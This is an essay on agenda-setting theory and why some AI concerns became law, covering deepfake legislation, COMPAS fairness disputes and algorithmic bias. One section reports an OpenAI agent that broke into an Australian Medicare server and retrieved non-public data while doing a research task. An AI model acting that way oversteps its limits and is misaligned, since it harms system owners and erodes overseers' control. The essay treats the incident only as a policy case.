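# Why some fringe AI concerns become policy within a decade and others do not

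## What counts as fringe, as policy and as a decade

Since the 1960s, researchers, journalists and campaigners have raised many concerns about artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies have acted on some of them, through laws, offices and internal rules, but not on others. Political scientists study this kind of selection as agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get officials' attention and others do not.

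Four concerns show the range of outcomes. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Algorithmic bias is systematically worse treatment of some groups by automated systems. Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of things that did not happen. Model welfare is the concern that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral consideration. At first, only a few specialists took up each concern. By the end of 2026, legislatures had passed binding laws on existential risk, algorithmic bias and deepfakes, but none to protect AI systems for their own sake.

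### From fringe to institutionalized

A concern is a claim that AI causes or will cause a particular kind of harm. It is fringe while few specialists hold it and it is absent from official agendas. It is institutionalized once it has a standing rule, budget or office that can outlast the people who started it. A minister's speech does not meet that standard, nor does a research team that would dissolve if its founder left.

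Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023), in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, similarly distinguish nascent from mature policy subsystems. A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and rules that usually handle one area, such as insurance or policing. In a nascent subsystem, the issue is new to the public agenda, governments have produced little policy on it, and its advocates have only recently become active. A mature subsystem has specialised organisations, dedicated units of government and existing policies.

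Lemke and two colleagues applied the distinction to German AI policy. They collected 1,035 statements that party representatives, officials, interest groups and scientists made in the press, in parliament and in a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019. They measured maturity by convergence, meaning whether people in these different settings had begun to discuss the same problems and remedies. Germany adopted a national AI strategy in 2018, midway through this period, and the debates did start to converge, but the researchers still class the subsystem as more nascent than mature. A government can evidently publish a strategy on a subject well before it has institutionalized that subject.

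Progress from fringe to institutionalized is therefore a matter of degree, and six stages of adoption help to locate a concern:

1. Named: people have a word for the harm. A Reddit user coined "deepfake" in 2017.
2. Organised: a group exists to work on it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000, became an early home for work on existential risk.
3. On an official agenda: officials discuss it as a problem for government. US federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 discussed fairness and other ethical questions at length.
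4. In a company rule: a developer binds itself. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let some of them end persistently abusive conversations, partly out of concern for their possible welfare.
5. In binding law: a legislature binds others. California passed a law in 2025 on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models.
6. Enforced: an authority uses the law against someone. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, alleging that its system produced more false matches in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

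Concerns do not always go through these stages in this order. Model welfare entered a company's rules with very little help from legislatures. The Federal Trade Commission acted against Rite Aid under a general consumer-protection statute that predates concerns about biased algorithms by decades.

A company rule and a law differ mainly in whom they bind. A company writes its rule for itself and can usually change it when it becomes expensive. A law binds even companies that never agreed to it, including those with the least interest in the problem, and the state can punish a breach. Legislators sometimes give company rules legal force. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that each company drafts itself. The legislature that passed a law can also repeal it.

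### Two ways to count ten years

A decade is a conventional timescale in policy research. Lemke and colleagues note that one leading school treats ten years as the typical minimum life of the subsystems it studies. They warn against relying on time alone, because some subsystems mature quickly while others still look nascent long after their creation.

The decade can start with the first published statement of the concern or with the first organised campaign, meaning a group that sets out to promote it. Both dates are open to dispute, as is the date of the first binding law, so the table gives early, well-known examples.

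| Concern | Starting point | Start | Early binding law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Published paper | 1965 | 2025 | 60 |
| Existential risk | Dedicated institute | 2000 | 2025 | 25 |
| Existential risk | Influential book | 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
| Algorithmic bias | Published paper | 1996 | 2021 | 25 |
| Algorithmic bias | Campaign group | 2016 | 2021 | 5 |
| Deepfakes | Coining of the word | 2017 | 2019 | 2 |
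| Deepfakes | Campaign by a human-rights group | 2018 | 2019 | 1 |
| Model welfare | Published paper | 1964 | None by 2026 | – |
| Model welfare | Dedicated organisation | 2024 | None by 2026 | – |

Whether algorithmic bias became policy within a decade depends on the start date. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published their classification of bias in computer systems in 1996, and New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software in 2021, 25 years later, which fails the ten-year test. Counted from 2016, when the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, the law took five years.

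Concern about existential risk has at least three possible starting points. The usual first citation is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, though Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. The 1965 paper is also an awkward choice for the first warning, because its abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The danger appears in a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

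The year 2000 also needs qualification, because the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says its founders originally aimed to accelerate smarter-than-human AI. They turned to making such systems safe only between 2000 and 2003. The last candidate is *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which set out the case for existential risk from AI.

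California's law came more than ten years after each of these three dates, though only eleven years after Bostrom's 2014 book. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which placed duties on developers of the most capable models, came ten years after the book. So existential risk became policy "within a decade" only if the count runs from Bostrom's book to the European act.

Deepfakes became policy within a decade from either starting point. Model welfare did not if the decade starts in 1964, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots. If it starts in 2024, when Eleos AI Research was set up to study AI welfare, the decade runs until 2034 and the result is still open.

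Counting the decade from the first campaign better suits the question of why some efforts succeed, because hardly anyone was trying to change policy before then. It probably makes the record look somewhat better than it is, since people are more likely to found a campaign when they expect it to succeed. Lemke and colleagues point out a related selection problem, which is that policy scholars have mostly studied subsystems that reached maturity, and these are likely to be the exceptions. Concerns that died early leave few records, and any list of successes will make adoption look more common than it is.

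### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published one of the most widely used theories of agenda-setting, based on the US federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that, in Kingdon's theory, three "streams" of activity run more or less independently, and major change requires all three to meet. Kingdon rejected the idea that policymaking follows a sequence in which officials notice a problem, commission a range of solutions and pick the best.

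In the problem stream, people compete to have a condition treated as a problem. A worsening statistic, the visible failure of an existing programme or a "focusing event" such as a disaster can bring this about. Officials can give serious attention to only a fraction of these conditions, and even a dramatic event may not hold their attention unless it confirms a worry people already had. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, add three requirements. The public must find the condition intolerable, government must be able to do something about it, and people must regard it as a legitimate area for government. A fake sexual image of a real person meets all three without much argument, whereas possible suffering in a computer program does not.

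In the policy stream, researchers, legislative staff and interest groups develop solutions slowly, often before anyone has asked for them. They circulate proposals, testify at hearings and revise one another's drafts. The proposals that survive look technically feasible, fit the values of the specialists involved, are affordable and are reasonably likely to win acceptance from the public and elected officials.

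The politics stream gives policymakers a motive to act. The public mood may shift, interest groups may apply pressure, or an election may replace officials whose beliefs had prevented action.

When the streams meet, a policy window opens, usually briefly. Attention moves on faster than anyone can write a workable law from scratch, so advocates need a proposal ready in advance. Kingdon called people who prepare this way "policy entrepreneurs". They invest time and money in a favoured solution and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone can use them.

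Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied the framework to 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government issued or collected between 2016 and 2020. Officials discussed ethics strikingly often in general statements but seldom made specific proposals about it. The events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and geopolitical rivalry. Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy fared better than inequality because people thought a technical fix could address it, whereas measures against inequality conflicted with prevailing American values. In Kingdon's terms, AI ethics was part of the problem stream but had too few acceptable solutions.

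Kingdon's original theory covers only how proposals reach the agenda, and many get no further. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, reviews later work that divides the process into an agenda window and a separate decision window. Advocates join a problem to a proposal in the first, and have to win the votes in the second, where vetoes and party numbers matter. Reaching the third stage of adoption is therefore separate from reaching the fifth, and what explains one may not explain the other.

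DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the criticism that scholars who use the framework share a vocabulary but not definitions, and measure its key concepts inconsistently. After any law passes, an analyst can find a problem, a solution and a political opening, and declare that the streams met. The framework is informative only if the analyst specifies beforehand what would count as each.

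### Long stillness and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones instead set out to explain why policy in most areas barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, begin their explanation with limited attention. A government faces thousands of issues, but its leaders can consider only a few at a time, so specialists in separate subsystems handle the rest out of public view.

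When a single interest dominates a subsystem, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. A monopoly depends on an institution responsible for the area and a simple, attractive public image of the policy. American civilian nuclear power once had both, with an image of economic progress and technical expertise. Within a monopoly, pressure for change meets resistance that restores the existing arrangement.

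The arrangement breaks down when opponents persuade people to accept a rival image of the issue, as critics of nuclear power did by associating it with danger and environmental damage. Newcomers then feel entitled to intervene, and the issue moves to Congress and the president. Attention now attracts more attention, and small events can have large effects. The newcomers often create their own institutions, which remain after the public loses interest.

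US crime policy in the late 1960s followed this course. Press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Then the three measures stopped moving together, and the subject went back to being handled mainly by specialists.

Broader evidence comes from Baumgartner and colleagues, who measured annual inflation-adjusted percentage changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If government adjusted smoothly to circumstances, these changes should form a normal, bell-shaped curve. The actual distribution had a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, with fewer moderate changes and more extreme ones than a normal curve predicts. This supports the claim that policy moves in bursts, but it does not let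 us predict when a particular burst will come.

If most of the time before a law passes is spent waiting, a concern can seem to have failed after nine years and still become law in the tenth. A ten-year test that counts from the first published statement will then mostly measure that waiting time.

The crime case also illustrates how hard it is to separate causes. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say whether press coverage, public opinion or congressional hearings came first, because each fed the others. Similar tangles are likely among the six explanations for the different fates of AI concerns:

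- Incidents: officials act after a real event in which an AI system did harm or nearly did, especially if the victims are identifiable.
- Demonstrations: a deliberate test or measurement convinces officials that a harm exists or is possible.
- Money: funders pay for the researchers, organisations and training that turn an idea into a profession, with proposals ready when a window opens.
- Company staff: employees who hold a concern persuade their employer to adopt a rule, without waiting for a legislature.
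- Media attention: heavy news coverage pushes a concern out of the hands of specialists and onto the agenda of elected officials.
- Legal fit with weak opposition: a concern becomes law when lawmakers can extend rules they already have and no powerful group has much reason to fight them.

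## Incidents with identifiable victims, and the case of deepfakes

Of the six explanations, the claim that incidents drive adoption is the most intuitive, and it is strongest when the victims are identifiable and can speak for themselves. A legislator who hears a fourteen-year-old describe fake nude pictures of herself doesn't need a forecast or a theory of AI risk to conclude that something went wrong. Hardly anyone will defend the person who made the pictures. The remedy is also easy to identify, since legislators can punish the maker or make the website take the pictures down.

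The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will readily pay to save a particular person but not to lower the death rate among strangers. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, but the experimental evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2023 researchers repeated one of the best-known experiments, which compared donations for a named girl with donations for millions of anonymous people, and found no difference. But besides arousing sympathy, a named victim can testify before a legislature, give interviews and come back the following year, and members may find it awkward to vote against her.

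### When a disaster changes policy

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997), as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or one group of people. Officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time, so the specialists who usually manage the issue cannot settle the matter before outsiders hear of it.

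Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention, because seismologists and engineers had already organised and came to hearings with proposals. Hurricanes did comparable damage, but no similar group of experts had organised around them, and Congress talked mostly about relief. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock over liability for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The effect of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was less clear. Opponents of nuclear power took it as proof of danger, while supporters pointed out that the safety systems had contained most of the radiation.

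These cases fit Kingdon's point about having a proposal ready. They also suggest that an event has more influence when the two sides cannot easily interpret it in opposite ways. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, add that focusing events work differently depending on the time and policy area.

Birkland prefers the term "potential" focusing events because nobody can know at the time whether an event will change anything. If researchers apply the label only after a law has passed, they will find that focusing events always lead to laws. Most of the research also concerns disasters with a clear beginning and end. Cases of sexual deepfakes built up over years, one victim at a time, with a few sudden peaks. The concept fits those peaks better than the years between them.

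### Deepfakes from 2017 to 2026

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Another user soon released an app that let people without programming skills do the same. Reddit banned the deepfakes forum in February 2018, but the technique had already spread. That April, the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub discovered a fake sexual video of herself, and she later wrote about what it had done to her. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Reporters at the technology news site 404 Media, who have interviewed victims for years, also say that sexual harassment has been the technology's most popular use from the start.

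Virginia, Texas and California passed the first state laws on deepfakes in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), a study of 319 state bills. Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to cover fakes. Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate. California created a right to sue over sexual deepfakes and banned deceptive fakes of candidates in the 60 days before an election.

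Few states followed at first. The CAID tracker of state AI legislation records one deepfake bill introduced in 2022, against 125 in 2025.

The next victims to attract wide attention were schoolgirls. In autumn 2023, boys at high schools in Westfield, New Jersey; Issaquah, Washington; and Aledo, Texas, used AI apps to turn ordinary photos of their classmates into fake nudes. A student at the Issaquah school told her father, a state senator, and Washington had a law on such images by March 2024. In Aledo, fakes of fourteen-year-old Elliston Berry stayed on Snapchat for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company.

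In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Within about a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously that July, but it lapsed without a vote in the House of Representatives.

A different bill, the Take It Down Act, became law first. Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2024. Berry campaigned for it, and the following year so did Melania Trump, the president's wife. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours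 of a valid request from the person shown, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to do so. Congress gave the platforms a year to prepare, so this requirement took effect only in May 2026.

It was therefore not yet in force when the largest scandal so far broke out. Around the start of 2026, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs posted on the site to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Senate responded on 13 January with another unanimous vote for the DEFIANCE Act, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. Britain brought forward the start of a law against creating such images.

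Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the Take It Down Act, whereas the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that records where members of Congress stand on the bill, sets out its terms. Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake of them without consent. They could also sue anyone who requested and received one, or who kept one in order to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and victims could claim their actual losses instead. They would have ten years to sue, and labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

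### Why one federal bill passed and the other stalled

The two bills are useful to compare because they address the same kind of victim and the Senate passed both in the same Congress without a dissenting vote. The Take It Down Act went from the Senate to the president's desk in about three months. The DEFIANCE Act has been in the House since January 2026 without a vote, even though Paris Hilton went back to Congress in November to lobby for it (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026).

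Neither sympathy for victims nor a lack of support from either party can explain this difference. *Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, from Senator Heinrich's office, lists sponsors ranging from Josh Hawley and Mike Lee on the right to Chuck Schumer and Peter Welch on the left.

The bill's lead sponsor in the House is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat and herself a target of sexual deepfakes. She blames the delay on her name being on the bill, according to DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a claim by unnamed sources that Republican leaders want to deny her a success before a possible presidential campaign in 2028. This claim is second-hand and comes from a strongly partisan outlet.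 The House also failed to vote on the 2024 version, so a future campaign may be only part of the reason.

Whatever their motive, House leaders control the timetable and can hold up a bill that almost nobody opposes in public. In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the campaign group Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not vote before its December break. In Signé's terms, the victims helped to open the agenda window twice, in 2024 and in 2026, but the decision window depended on House leaders. The president's wife supported the Take It Down Act, while those leaders had reason to dislike a sponsor of the DEFIANCE Act.

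### Why most state laws came after 2023

Deepfake bills have had far more success in the states. By 30 July 2026, 49 states had passed at least one deepfake law, 48 had passed laws on pornographic deepfakes and 33 had passed laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics (Ryan, 2026). Only 36 of the 48 states with pornographic deepfake laws cover both sexual images of children and intimate images of adults, and the other twelve cover just one. The pace has also begun to slow, with 58 new laws by late July 2026, compared with 64 by the same point in 2025.

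Counts of political deepfake laws vary by tracker. In 2024, NBC News' *States are rapidly adopting laws regulating political deepfakes* counted 19 states, while Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, published after that year's election, compared the laws of 18. The counts differ partly because trackers define deepfake laws differently and only some include laws that no longer apply. Ballotpedia's count of 33 states includes Massachusetts and Hawaii, whose laws are no longer in effect, and California, whose law a federal judge struck down in 2025.

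States enacted 87% of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later, which is a bigger problem for the incident explanation. There had been victims since 2017, and some, like Ayyub, had spoken publicly since 2018. If identifiable victims were enough, the laws should have come sooner. At least three things changed in the meantime, and each could explain the delay.

The first is that the tools became easier to use. In 2017, a convincing face swap required hundreds of pictures of the target, a powerful graphics card and many hours of processing. By 2023, an app could produce a fake nude from one photograph in seconds. As a result, people with no public profile became victims, and schoolchildren could be perpetrators. Easier tools explain why the harm grew, but a legislature still has to notice that growth before it can respond.

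The second is a change in who the victims were. Fame alone explains little, because celebrities were the original targets. Samantha Cole's first article about the Reddit videos, for Vice in December 2017, already named Taylor Swift as one of the women shown. No legislature reacted to those videos, but deepfake images of Swift in 2024 led to a Senate bill within about a week. The 2024 images reached tens of millions of people on a mainstream network, and Congress had spent the previous year discussing AI.

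Cases with child victims fit the timing of the laws better. Most state legislatures convene in January, so the school cases of autumn 2023 were fresh when the 2024 sessions opened. In Washington State, it is easy to trace how a school case led to a statute. But New Jersey, home of the widely reported Westfield case, did not pass a law until April 2025, after many states with no famous victim had acted. A local victim may speed up a law, but states evidently don't need one to legislate, and some that have one still take longer.

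The third possible cause of the surge is general attention to AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators became interested in AI of every kind. The National Conference of State Legislatures recorded AI bills in at least 25 states in 2023 and at least 45 in 2024. Laws on election deepfakes, which were unrelated to the cases involving schoolgirls, multiplied in the same months. *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review note, counted four states with such laws in late 2023, and Ballotpedia (2024) counted seventeen by 21 June 2024. The two counts may use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of this size. If child victims had been the main cause of the surge, laws on sexual images should have increased sharply and laws on election deepfakes much less.

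General attention to AI cannot be the whole explanation either, because every AI concern benefited from it and few others produced laws in nearly every state. The most likely explanation combines the three causes. Cheap tools created many more victims, including children, and the arrival of ChatGPT made legislators willing to consider AI bills. The victims then helped determine which of those bills passed almost everywhere. This is a weaker claim than the one that opened this section, because identifiable victims help explain why legislators chose deepfakes over other AI concerns, while other causes explain much of the timing. The dates alone cannot show how much each cause contributed, since all three arrived within about eighteen months.

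### Political deepfakes and the missing evidence of harm

Laws on political deepfakes present the opposite difficulty, since legislators passed them with very little proof that anyone had been harmed.

The best-known example in California's 2019 debate was a video in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appeared to be drunk. Someone had made it without AI by slowing down a real recording. California passed the bill despite opposition from the state's newspaper publishers. According to *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, the publishers argued that disinformation was an old problem that already had a remedy in more speech. They pointed out that The Washington Post and others had quickly exposed the Pelosi video.

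Five years later there was a little more evidence. NBC News identified at least two major cases in 2024 in which a deepfake might have misled large numbers of voters. The clearest example that year was in January, when a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and in effect told them not to vote in the state's primary. Biden won the primary, and nobody has shown that the calls changed the result. Tech Policy Press found that people hardly used the new state laws during the 2024 campaign. The laws may have deterred offenders, but it seems at least as likely that there were few offences to pursue.

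Most states passed laws on political deepfakes even though there were real incidents but almost no demonstrated electoral damage. Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers this, because such an event need only reveal that greater harm is possible. A vivid example can therefore take the place of a proven injury. Legislators also had a personal reason to find the danger believable, since they stand for election and any of them could be the subject of a fake released two days before the vote.

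The lack of evidence may be one reason the laws on political deepfakes are lenient, though free-speech law is probably the larger one, as courts have already struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Most states allow a political deepfake if it carries a disclosure, and by Ryan's account only four ban them without that exception. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) notes that Minnesota and Texas apply their bans for a set number of days before an election, while Maryland's applies all year. States treat sexual deepfakes more harshly. In Michigan, for instance, they can carry a sentence of up to a year in prison.

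### The Medicare breach in Australia

A cybersecurity incident with no identifiable victims tests the explanation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to Medicare's statistics service, where it found a way to make the server run its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal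 information or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The timing departs from Birkland's definition, under which the public and officials find out together, because the company knew first, then one agency, then ministers, and finally the public.

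Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, but the government's response was large. Within weeks, it ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). It also set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review. On 10 November it announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Companies could be penalised for breaching security obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents rapidly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists further proposed duties, including risk assessments and security controls during development as well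 as after release.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider changes to the criminal law, and the review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* says the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness, and calls it a "valuable, galvanising opportunity".

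Australia was already preparing AI legislation, so the breach did not prompt the new policy. The government had abandoned plans for a dedicated AI act in 2025, then changed course in July 2026, two months before it heard of the breach. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release of 15 July, promised national AI standards, with legislation expected early in 2027, and created an Office of AI to carry them out. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also describes the government as toughening its language before the news broke.

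The breach seems to have changed what the planned law would contain. According to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, the July proposals were mostly about electricity and water for data centres and payment for Australian writers and artists. They mentioned safety only in general terms. The November proposals added a regulator, independent checks of models and compulsory reporting, and several of these additions closely matched what had gone wrong. For example, OpenAI had taken months to report the breach, and the government now proposed to penalise slow reporting. This match is better evidence of the breach's influence than the order of events, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in other countries during the same period, and ministers might have reached the same proposals without a breach at home.

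A strong response therefore did not require named victims. The nearest thing to a victim was the Australian government, which had found an intruder in its own systems. State legislators could similarly imagine themselves as the targets of election deepfakes. In both cases lawmakers felt exposed, and this may have had the same effect as a sympathetic victim among the public. In Australia, the regulator, the reporting duty and the criminal offence are all still proposals, and the government does not expect to legislate until 2027.

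## Measurements and demonstrations, and the case of algorithmic bias

Unlike a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself, a job applicant rejected by a biased program usually doesn't know that she has been wronged, because she sees only her own rejection. The bias becomes visible only when somebody collects many decisions and compares how different groups fared. Until then, there is no victim to testify and very little for legislators to respond to, so the case that measurement causes policy is strongest for algorithmic bias. Legislators can also use the measurement as a remedy by requiring companies to repeat it.

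### From a classification to a count

Friedman and Nissenbaum classified bias in computer systems by its origin in a 1996 paper, but they did not measure it. The origin could be prejudice already present in society, a technical limitation, or a change in who used the system and for what. One of their examples was airline reservation software that listed its owner's flights ahead of its rivals'.

When the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google, an advertisement from a public-records company suggested that she had been arrested, although the company had no arrest record for her. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney searched two websites for 2,184 full names of real people, using first names that earlier research had found mostly among black babies or mostly among white ones. Names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up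 advertisements suggesting an arrest in 81 to 95% of searches, compared with 0 to 60% for names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. The gap across the whole sample was smaller. On the busier site, names associated with black people were 25% more likely to bring up such an advertisement than names associated with white people.

No law followed, and Sweeney's discussion suggests why. US employment law could help only a person with an arrest record who could prove that an employer had used the advertisement, and the advertiser could claim a right to free speech. It was also unclear who had caused the pattern Sweeney had measured, and therefore who should fix it. The records company said it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, so Google's software might have learned the difference from the public's clicks.

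### COMPAS and its error rates

American courts use statistical scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One of the most popular is COMPAS, a commercial product from equivant, formerly Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation that called the scores biased against black defendants.

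ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters used a public-records request to obtain scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014. They kept those from before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. A medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years counted as reoffending. They calculated error rates from 7,214 defendants of all races, with these results for the two largest groups:

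| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated a risk. Among those who did, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk.

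Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the finding of racial bias outright. Its defence relied on the comparison in the table's last row, which shows that a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on the related ground that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. They had no stake in the product, though Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which has its own risk score.

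ProPublica also mistakenly kept people it could not follow for two years if they had reoffended, while dropping those who had not. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake lowers the figures in the last row of the table but hardly changes those in the first two rows, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

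### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe and ProPublica were using different definitions of fairness, and a tool can satisfy one while failing the other. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 80% of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% for the first and 20% for the second.

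In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 400 of them. Those 400 are 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, and 100 of them are false alarms. Another 500 people do not reoffend, so the false alarm rate is 20%. In the second group, 200 people reoffend and the tool catches 160. Those are again 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 200 people, and 40 of them are false alarms. But 800 people in this group do not reoffend, so the false alarm rate is 5%. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a false alarm in the first group as in the second.

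Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the general relationship:

False alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, V is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and M is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. If V and M are the same for two groups, the group with the higher p must have the higher false alarm rate. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, COMPAS could not have predictive parity (the same V for both groups) without some imbalance in its errors.

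Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof covers any way of assigning risk scores, so a court would face the same conflict if human judges estimated the risk instead.

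The mathematics does not settle which definition a court should prefer. Chouldechova shows that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates mean that people who would not have reoffended face heavier penalties on average in one group than in the other. That is a reason to care about ProPublica's measure. Equivant could answer that equalising the error rates would make the same score mean different things for different defendants. Both measures also use arrests as a record of crime. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the recorded difference in reoffending reflects policing.

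Judges and legislators responded to the dispute cautiously. In July 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill to bar pretrial risk scores that had not been shown to be free of bias. The version it passed dropped that condition and opened the tools' data and records to public inspection. A law requiring tools to be "free of bias" would have had to specify a measure of bias. Otherwise, a vendor could have chosen one that its product passed. The dispute probably made bias in risk scores harder to legislate against, although courts and prosecutors who wanted to keep the scores would have been an obstacle anyway.

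### Gender Shades and the companies' response

Facial analysis was an easier subject, because a company could reduce its errors for one group without increasing them for another. A system that makes almost no errors on anyone comes close to perfect prediction, one of the two exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues allow.
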